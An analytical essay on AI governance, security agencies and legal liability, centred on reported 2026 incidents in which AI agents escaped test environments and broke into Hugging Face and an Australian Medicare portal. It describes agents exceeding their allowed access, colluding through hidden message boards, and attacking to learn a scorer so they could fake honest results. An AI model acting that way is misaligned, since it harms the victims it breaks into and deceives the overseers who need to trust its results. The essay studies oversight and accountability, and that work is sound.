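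Some federal policy still addresses whether AI can be controlled. On 5 June 2026 Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the systems they adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The agencies therefore have to consider whether the models they buy might disobey, but the test for everyone else's models covers only hacking.

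NSPM-11 also tells the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director to help companies secure their data centres and advanced AI. The worry here is that somebody will steal or sabotage the technology, so the AI companies are potential victims.

### A suspended model and a new czar

The government has gone beyond voluntary review at least once. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, but it doesn't name the model or the legal power that officials used. Section 3 of the order would not have prevented this, because it only rules out treating that section as authority for licensing and doesn't limit other powers. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply.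 A company could reasonably wonder whether showing the NSA an unfinished model might lead to a suspension.

On 4 October 2026 Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar as well. Clayton had earlier been chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he will lead a "Super Intelligence Force" whose other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research. Trump named no one from the NSA, CISA or NIST in his list of members.

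Clayton had called super intelligence "a national security issue" in a television interview the month before. Lotz and Curi (2026), in *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, report that Trump had been warming to him as somebody who took the security threats seriously, even though Trump had called fears that AI threatens humanity a hoax. So Trump could apparently reject the warning about loss of control and still accept the one about national security. But convenience may also have played a part, since Trump replied "He's right here. That's a good idea" when Axios suggested Clayton's name.

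Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde would probably call this a partial case of securitisation, their term for using a threat to survival to justify exceptional measures. An intelligence chief now coordinates AI policy, but the informal title "czar" carries no legal powers of its own. Trump has asked for cooperation far more often than he has claimed emergency authority.

Others want CISA to lead. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed adding AI to the 16 sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure, with CISA in charge of protecting it from cyberattack. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov wrote the proposal, and *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports their reasoning. They argue that so many industries now depend on a few models that one attack could spread across several sectors, and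 that CISA already oversees eight sectors and is used to problems that cross between them. The article cites Iranian drone attacks on Amazon data centres as a warning.

The designation would mostly bring help, such as threat intelligence, free security services and assistance after an attack. It would protect the AI industry rather than supervise it, although the proposal covers the systems companies use to evaluate and align their models. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that any attempt to name a federal lead for AI security would set off a turf war. Commerce and the Treasury already have prominent roles, so all three departments could describe the same data centre in terms that suit their own powers.

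### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency wanted them to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with it. The two companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

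On 5 December the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They wrote that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not think the weaknesses posed an immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

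The NSA was worried about what other people might do with the laboratories' results, much as biosecurity advisers were about the H5N1 papers. There had been no accident, and nobody had accused the laboratories themselves of misuse. Like the biosecurity advisers, the NSA could only make requests.

The NSA had a similar problem in the late 1970s, when academics began publishing strong encryption methods. It had no general power to stop them, and in 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that authors send their papers to the agency for voluntary review before publication. A request from the NSA carries more weight in 2026 because the agency also tests AI companies' models.

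The NSA also has mixed interests, since it breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the agency had weakened a random number generator that NIST had published as a standard. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used code might therefore doubt that the NSA would always want it fixed quickly.

### Britain keeps working on loss of control

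Britain made a similar name change, with different results. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study crimes that people might commit with AI, such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

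The UK AI Security Institute kept working on loss of control, which the British government counted as a security risk. In April 2025 its researchers published RepliBench, which tests whether AI systems can copy themselves, for example by obtaining computing power and spreading their own code. That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control.

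The institute also stayed in the science and technology department, and it still had no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In the United States, the announced duties of a body that remained in the Commerce Department no longer included loss of control. Officials can evidently count loss of control as "security" or leave it out.

Diplomacy may have influenced the British timing. Three days before Kyle's announcement, Vice President Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Dropping the word from the institute's name would have been an easy way to please the US government, particularly if most of the research could continue.

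### Agents that nobody instructed

Security agencies can take up an AI problem that involves no human attacker, as they did after the events of summer 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The Hugging Face intrusion was one of these cases. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

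The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get round the limits its operator has set. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies count an agent's actions as instructed if they result from an attacker hiding commands in a web page the agent reads or planting a back door in a model, so the guidance excludes these cases.

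This standard leads to the opposite of a prosecutor's view of the hospital case. A criminal who orders an agent to delete 40,000 patient records has not caused a control incident, because the agent did as it was told. A billing firm's agent that finds an old password and deletes the records without being asked probably has caused one.

The guidance also distinguishes control incidents, which an AI system causes, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. An escaped agent that breaks into another company's systems causes both. But an agent that moves a machine or makes a payment without permission may cause only a control incident, so the NSA has now co-written advice on events that need not involve hacking.

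The ten recommended practices run from preparation to reporting. Companies should give agents only the access they need, write down in advance when to shut a test down, and assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points. Companies should also record near misses, as airlines do, and report incidents to the government and the public.

Johnson singles out the warning against relying only on other AI systems to watch the models in testing. Earlier that month, Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told Congress this practice was common because the tests produce more data than people can read. The agencies also want companies to work with independent auditors. Critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on METR and a few similar groups, and ask why the companies do not hire established cybersecurity firms.

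The agencies' expertise probably explains their involvement better than the misuse frame does. NSA (2026) describes control incidents as actions "outside of the user's intent" and gives examples that would be familiar to anyone who investigates hackers, such as forbidden network connections, data moved where it should not be, and systems compromised through a software flaw. Containing an AI agent requires much of the same knowledge as containing a human intruder.

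The agencies' interest also began before the summer. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance on adopting AI agents, written with the NSA and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to ExecutiveGov, the risks it covered included how agents behave and who is accountable for them.

In October the agencies gained a subject to advise on. All ten practices are voluntary, including the one about notifying the government, so a laboratory that ignores them breaks no rule. Two weeks earlier, six AI companies had signed another voluntary accord with Trump, on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under sections 3 and 4 of Executive Order 14409, the security side can make a formal decision about a model or bring charges, but those powers still concern hacking and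 the people who might do it. Describing a risk as misuse seems to have mattered more for formal powers than for advice.

Some proposals would give a security body power over accidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that each company write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, arguing that the model is safe enough. Any event that weakened one of the company's claims in that document would count as an incident, even without an attack, so nobody would need to establish intent. The company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could demand information about the cause.

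Whether an AI attack is deliberate may at first matter little to its victims. On 1 December 2026, CISA warned in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* of hackers using AI agents to break into federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. CISA says these agents make attacks faster and more numerous but exploit the same weaknesses as before. It advises taking systems off the public internet where possible, installing patches promptly and requiring stronger logins. Those steps would also help against an agent that had escaped from a laboratory.

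### Whether security agencies should lead

The best argument for putting security agencies in charge is that publishing a test of hacking ability can be dangerous. If the NSA released its questions, companies could train their models to pass or deliberately fail, and attackers would learn which techniques the agency considers most serious. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable. The NSA can also compare a model's skills with its intelligence on foreign hackers, which a civilian tester might never see.

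The security agencies have also moved quickly. The White House reported that it had finished the testing framework by the order's 60-day deadline, while the policies on DNA screening and cyber incident reporting both missed their deadlines by more than a year. But agencies can move faster when they don't have to collect public comments or defend the result in court.

Those missing steps are also the main weakness. Ropes & Gray points out that the criteria do not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards, and that a foreign developer may hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. The order creates no enforceable rights against the government. Members of Congress who oversee intelligence can ask to see classified results, but outside researchers cannot check whether the tests measure what the NSA thinks they do. And if the tests concern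 only hacking, the people who run them may miss a model that is dangerous in another way.

The secrecy also extends beyond the test questions. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would share it only with a group of companies that might take part. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered and whether companies that joined could share their models with other governments. Attackers would learn little from the answers, but the answers matter a good deal to a British institute that wants to test the same model for loss of control.

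## How accidents stay with the laboratories

When an AI system does harm that nobody ordered, the company that built it holds most of the evidence about why: the model, the logs and often a record of the model's reasoning. The victim can see only what happened on its own computers. The NTSB investigates plane crashes, but no American agency has the job of finding out why an AI agent misbehaved. In the summer of 2026 the developers therefore investigated their own agents and decided which outsiders could help.

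### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a large online library of AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it never planned to release, could break into software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran them as agents in an environment intended to keep them off the open internet.

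On 8 July some of the agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some joined even after reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assigned task. No person wanted the break-in, so it was an accident in the sense used here.

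Hugging Face detected the intruder, shut it out and announced the break-in on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an AI agent was responsible, but not whose model it ran on. On 17 July OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data were safe. An alert inside OpenAI started an investigation on 19 July, and the next day the two companies realised that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the break-in.

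The victim therefore knew about the break-in a week before the developer did. But only the developer could say which models had done it, what their instructions were and how they had reasoned.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. In early July agents caused an outage, and investigating staff found that agents had taken control of a shared software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the escape. OpenAI concedes in its report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

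On 6 July OpenAI told one outside company, the maker of the affected software, about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had found. Security researchers routinely report flaws to software makers, and the custom works well for getting them fixed. But it doesn't require anyone to say that an AI agent found the flaw while ignoring its limits.

### The investigators OpenAI invited

The public learned about the intrusion in stages, mostly from the two companies.

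| Date in 2026 | Source | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken in, model unknown |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible, during a test |
| 28 and 29 July | OpenAI | The second model was an internal prototype; the names of its outside advisers |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | A technical account with code and evidence from its systems |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had been using improvised message boards since May |
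| 26 August | OpenAI | A 37-page technical report |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | A 91-page report on the agents' behaviour |

For most of this period outsiders, including the victim, Hugging Face, could do little except make requests. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoiding journalists' questions by saying the company was still investigating. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

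OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had caused the 2024 outage, to check its main findings. The technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts hired to help OpenAI's outside lawyers. American companies often hire investigators through their lawyers after a breach, partly because it can help them keep the findings from people who later sue, though courts do not always allow it.

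METR and Redwood had the different task of forming their own view of how the agents had behaved. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data each time. They read about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and spoke at some length to nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000.

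OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the first message boards in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The researchers could ask what the agents did, why, and whether they hid it, but not whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

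The account of the training therefore comes from OpenAI alone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted some training had rewarded agents for using methods the company had not intended, which may have encouraged the behaviour.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR writes that OpenAI cut nothing important to the conclusions, except in the places METR marks.

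The researchers could not run the model that did most of the damage because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They had far too many transcripts to read by hand, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, to analyse them. They could not rule out that these agents had deceived them. This weakness had little to do with OpenAI's terms, since a government inspector with full legal powers would have faced the same number of transcripts.

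The outsiders still changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that the models had been after the test's solutions. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it look as if they had found the answers honestly. That motive is more worrying because it involves deceiving the people running the test, and it might never have come out if OpenAI had investigated alone.

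Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt the company gave the agents and has none of the code or evidence that made Hugging Face's account so specific. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check it.

In a footnote, METR's researchers write that they were "consciously aware" that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. This affected their judgement while they were drafting and negotiating redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. A crash investigator has no reason to worry about this, because the Board does not need an airline's invitation.

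A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the LessWrong version of the report, made much the same comparison. The commenter blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted the company to allow the kind of access the NTSB gets, or else Congress to require such access after sufficiently severe incidents.

Public bodies had some power. In late August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. But a subpoena comes after the event and serves an inquiry into whether someone broke the law. Nobody in government could take control of OpenAI's logs in the first week, decide what to investigate and publish the findings, whether or not anyone had broken the law. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined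 an invitation to testify on 30 September.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a bill that would have left the same gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House two days after OpenAI's announcement, would require reports of certain grave events only when they happen outside "structured testing", and this incident began during such testing.

### A tip about a website

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. At the Senate hearing, Andy Kim of New Jersey worried that many such incidents might never become public. News of an earlier incident in Australia took three months to reach the prime minister's office.

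Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health body. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

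OpenAI's security team found the case while reviewing old training and test runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, at an address the public uses to report security flaws. Nobody there noticed the email until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the case nine days after the email arrived.

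OpenAI's email said that one of its models had "identified" a "security vulnerability". It also said that the model had used the flaw to read internal files and create a new one. But the email looked like a helpful tip about a website and reached the people who repair the website, who began fixing the flaw. If OpenAI had told the prime minister's department that its agent had broken into a government system, different people would probably have read the message within hours. A busy inbox and a weekend also explain some of the delay.

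The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), later found that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were "well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity" but could not recognise an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether anything new had happened, so they did not consider the wider implications early. This is strong evidence that the framing of an incident matters, because the government was describing how its own system classified the case.

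In a notice published on 24 July, Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), had earlier described the Hugging Face intrusion even more mildly, as "testing conducted by OpenAI". An OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal five weeks before that notice, and OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until seven weeks after it.

The mild descriptions did not last. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). The company apologised and set up an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). The Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia joined the prime minister's department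 in the review (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026).

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The recommendation on reporting is only to "consider" making AI companies report incidents, including misaligned behaviour. *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, describes reporting as mandatory. An accident that did little direct damage may therefore give Australia an AI regulator. But the government could not start work until the company told it what had happened, and it had to rely on the company's account of what the agent had done.

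### When a customer is to blame

Laboratories treat misuse differently from accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ investigators who look for customers using their models for fraud, hacking or propaganda. Both companies ban those customers' accounts and publish regular reports on what the investigators find.

In September 2025, for example, Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. It concluded that the Chinese state was behind them. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, warned victims and worked with the authorities, and in November it published an account of the campaign. Anthropic was a witness, much like the company in the hospital case whose agent a criminal had rented. A company reporting an accident has to admit its own failure, whereas Anthropic could report that it had caught someone else.

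The laboratory still has a good deal of discretion over which misuse it reports. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of to a national clearing house, but it imposes no such duty for most other kinds of misuse. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a user in British Columbia over violent content. Staff considered telling the police but decided the case did not meet the company's standard of a credible and imminent threat. The following February the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then contacted the police, and later loosened its standard for referrals.

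Laboratories decide when to report misuse as well as accidents, but misuse cases have an outside authority ready to take them. Police forces have procedures for handling a named suspect and a record of what the suspect typed, but not for handling a research model that broke into a library of datasets to get a better score.

### Who decides inside the company

The leading companies have written frameworks that define when a model's abilities require stronger protection. These frameworks also distinguish misuse from misalignment, though the misuse thresholds are generally better developed. The versions below date from 2025.

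| Framework | Thresholds for misuse | How it treats misalignment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Help with biological or chemical weapons; hacking | No separate threshold; high-risk models also need protection against misaligned behaviour | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Help with weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation | Separate, exploratory levels for reasoning that could let a model undermine human control | Internal safety and compliance councils |
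| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Help with weapons | If a model can automate much AI research, the company must make a written case that it has dealt with the risk of misaligned goals | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |

In all three companies, the same senior people decide on both accident and misuse risks. Calling a risk one or the other changes the safeguards and perhaps the team that does the work, but not who decides. A government, by contrast, might send a misuse case to the FBI and find that nobody was responsible for handling an accident.

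Thresholds are easier to set for misuse than for misalignment. A tester can measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task, whereas a test for misalignment has to allow for a model that behaves well only while somebody is watching. Testing can also cause an accident, as it did in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability at the time, which is mainly a question about misuse.

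Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that some safety experts think the intrusion put OpenAI's models at the "critical" level for hacking. That is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, and it calls for safeguards while a model is still in development. On 28 July OpenAI announced that it would take the matter to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee after finishing its review, so the company itself would decide whether its models had reached that level.

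### Audits, residents and assessors

The first of the autumn's remedies was the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an accord on internal controls and audits that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

The commitments are only "morally binding", a phrase Duball quotes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He takes them as a sign that the United States will keep to self-regulation. Londono (2026) welcomes that approach in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, but notes that questions about governing these models remain unanswered. For the problem exposed in July, the obvious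 question is what happens when a company signs and then refuses to let an auditor see something embarrassing, since doing so would break its word but not the law.

The next two remedies put outsiders inside the companies before anything goes wrong. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

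OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These arrangements improve on those made in the summer. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack ended, and then spent much of its time working out how to read the records. Somebody already on site, with wide enough access, might have asked why the test was still running after the alarm of 27 June. Anthropic's terms also appear to give METR more freedom to publish than it had in August, when OpenAI could remove anything not already public.

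Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is useful, but it makes METR look more independent than it is. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement if it disliked the reports. METR now also works inside two competing companies and needs the goodwill of both, so the worry in its August footnote has, if anything, grown.

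The argument for leaving investigations to the companies is that they know their own systems best. PM&C accepts that developers have the "greatest visibility" of what their models can do, and wants to cooperate closely with them for that reason. OpenAI's researchers had to explain to METR how the datasets were put together. Voluntary investigation was also quick. Both reports appeared 36 days after OpenAI's announcement, while the NTSB took four years to investigate TWA 800. But METR accepts that a fast report cannot settle everything. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises METR's proposal for fuller inquiries into how training produces such behaviour, which could take weeks or months and would need deep access.

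But needing a company's knowledge is not a good reason to let the company set the questions. The NTSB could not analyze a modern airliner's software without the manufacturer either, so it makes the manufacturer a party to the investigation. The company's engineers work alongside the Board's, while the Board controls the scope, the findings and the date of publication. A public body could do the same for AI by appointing METR, or a similar organization, to investigate, with OpenAI's staff still there to explain the data.

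Candour is the harder problem. METR found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming during an unusually busy month. They might be less open with an investigator sent under legal authority, particularly once they had learned from Liu's hearing report that a lawsuit over the intrusion was already under way. METR's reports lack the legal protection that keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages.

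## Courts and consumer protection

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would rather withhold, which METR could not do at OpenAI. But a plaintiff or prosecutor first needs a legal claim, and most claims require proof of someone's state of mind. Proving this can be the hardest part of the case when an AI agent breaks into a computer system without being told to, because the people behind the agent may have been careless without intending a break-in.

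| What someone must prove | Main legal route | How it fits an unasked break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: a person meant to get in | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Badly |
| Knowledge: a person knew it was happening, or almost certainly would | California's computer-access law | Depends on what the company knew, and when |
| Recklessness: a person saw a serious risk and ignored it | The federal act's reckless-damage offence | Badly, because the offence also requires an intentional break-in |
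| Negligence: a person failed to take reasonable care | Negligence suits under state law | Well, if the victim suffered the right kind of loss |
| No state of mind | Product liability; consumer protection law | Depends on whether there is a defective product, or an injured or misled consumer |

### A break-in that nobody intended

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the obvious law to use against hackers, and Executive Order 14409 tells prosecutors to use it against people who hack with AI. For AI agents, lawyers have concentrated on section 1030(a)(5)(B), because it mentions recklessness. Under that section a prosecutor must prove that the defendant:

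1. accessed a protected computer, which in practice means almost any computer on the internet;
2. did so intentionally;
3. had no authorisation;
4. caused damage as a result;
5. was reckless about the damage.

Recklessness matters only at the fifth step. Even if a jury found that OpenAI was reckless to run hacking tests with some safeguards turned off, the prosecutor would still have to show that somebody meant to get into Hugging Face's computers, and OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to stay inside the test. The offence is something like a burglar knocking over a candle and setting fire to the house, which differs from a neighbour burning the house down without breaking in, though the neighbour may have been just as reckless.

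Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic about a prosecution. They argue that it could be reckless to disable a highly capable model's safeguards, leave it connected to the outside world and set it to exploit software flaws. They rely partly on the Morris ruling and partly on *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused unintended damage. Both cases show that people can be liable for what a program does after they release it. But Morris built his worm to enter other people's computers, and Porsche sent its update to the cars on purpose, so neither court had to consider a defendant who meant to keep the program contained.

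Cohen and colleagues also point out that the CFAA lets victims sue for damages. Hugging Face would face a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor, but it would still have to prove a violation of the act, including that the access was intentional.

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, would not bring a CFAA charge under the present wording. Bailey is also unsure that an amendment would help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes a similar problem, that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, but suggests that Congress may need to act.

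Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate hearing on 30 September that the reports on the intrusion would read like an indictment, complete with a confession, if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" throughout. The substitution matters because a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work for its benefit, but software is not an employee. A 2025 article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, explains that corporate guilt depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. Its example is a struggling hospital whose billing agent learns to inflate its claims to the government. The government loses money to what looks like fraud, but no person committed it "knowingly and willfully".

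### Which person does the accessing

A dispute about online shopping has given courts a first chance to decide who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent acts. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected, and in March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that the company needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

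The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, lifted that order in August. Wu explains in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the court thought the user was the one accessing Amazon, because the assistant worked through the browser on the user's own machine. The court left open whether a company with more control over its agent might count as the one accessing the site. Techdirt's Mike Masnick took the ruling to mean that the one accessing a site is always a person, and that the hard part is working out which person.

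OpenAI had much more control than Perplexity. It both made and used the agents, so a court might more easily find that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers. That finding would answer Masnick's question without showing that anyone at the company intended the access.

Wu would ask whom the agent was acting for. If an agent follows its user's directions, the company behind it should normally inherit the user's permission to enter a system, unless the company uses that access for its own purposes. The rule works well for shopping, where customers are allowed to use their own accounts. But in the hospital case, the AI company would have no permission to inherit, because the billing firm had no right to use the password its agent found.

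### Companies that have been warned

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company whose agents broke into someone else's systems could plausibly say it didn't know they could. After three or four such break-ins, another would be "at a minimum knowing", Kajunju told Johnson.

I would put the effect of those warnings one step lower, at recklessness.

Criminal law usually treats people as knowing that something will happen only if they are practically certain of it. A laboratory that has read about several escapes knows that its next test could end in one, which is closer to being aware of a risk. But Deborah Stone's point about manufacturers helps Kajunju, because a company that ran enough tests might be able to predict roughly how many would end in a break-in, even if it could not say which.

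Justice Department policy makes the argument harder to use in a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI began investigating only after the attack had ended. The case would be much stronger if staff had watched the attack and let it continue.

The FBI seems unlikely to test any of this soon. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the bureau's director, Kash Patel, suggested at a congressional hearing in September that it should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". The FBI had not announced any investigation by then. Patel is using almost exactly the distinction between accident and misuse to decide which cases the bureau takes. But he also described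 this as a question of resources, so a larger budget might change which cases it takes, even if they were described the same way.

Former prosecutors disagree about how easily the companies could be prosecuted. Michael Zweiback, who led a cybercrime section in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and might decide to make an example of one. Kiran Raj, a former senior official at the department, thought it a "pretty big stretch" to say that any of these companies intended the hacks. He added that an agent's apparent intention would be hard to attribute to the company.

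### California's rule against blaming the AI

California's own computer-access law, Section 502 of the state's Penal Code, is worded more broadly. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses "or causes to be accessed" any computer. Those extra words could cover a company that launches an agent but never accesses the victim's computer itself.

On 29 September 2026 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI under this law in San Francisco. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of taking or using data and introducing a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code such as a virus. Liu reports that LASST, which is not seeking damages, is asking for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without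 permission.

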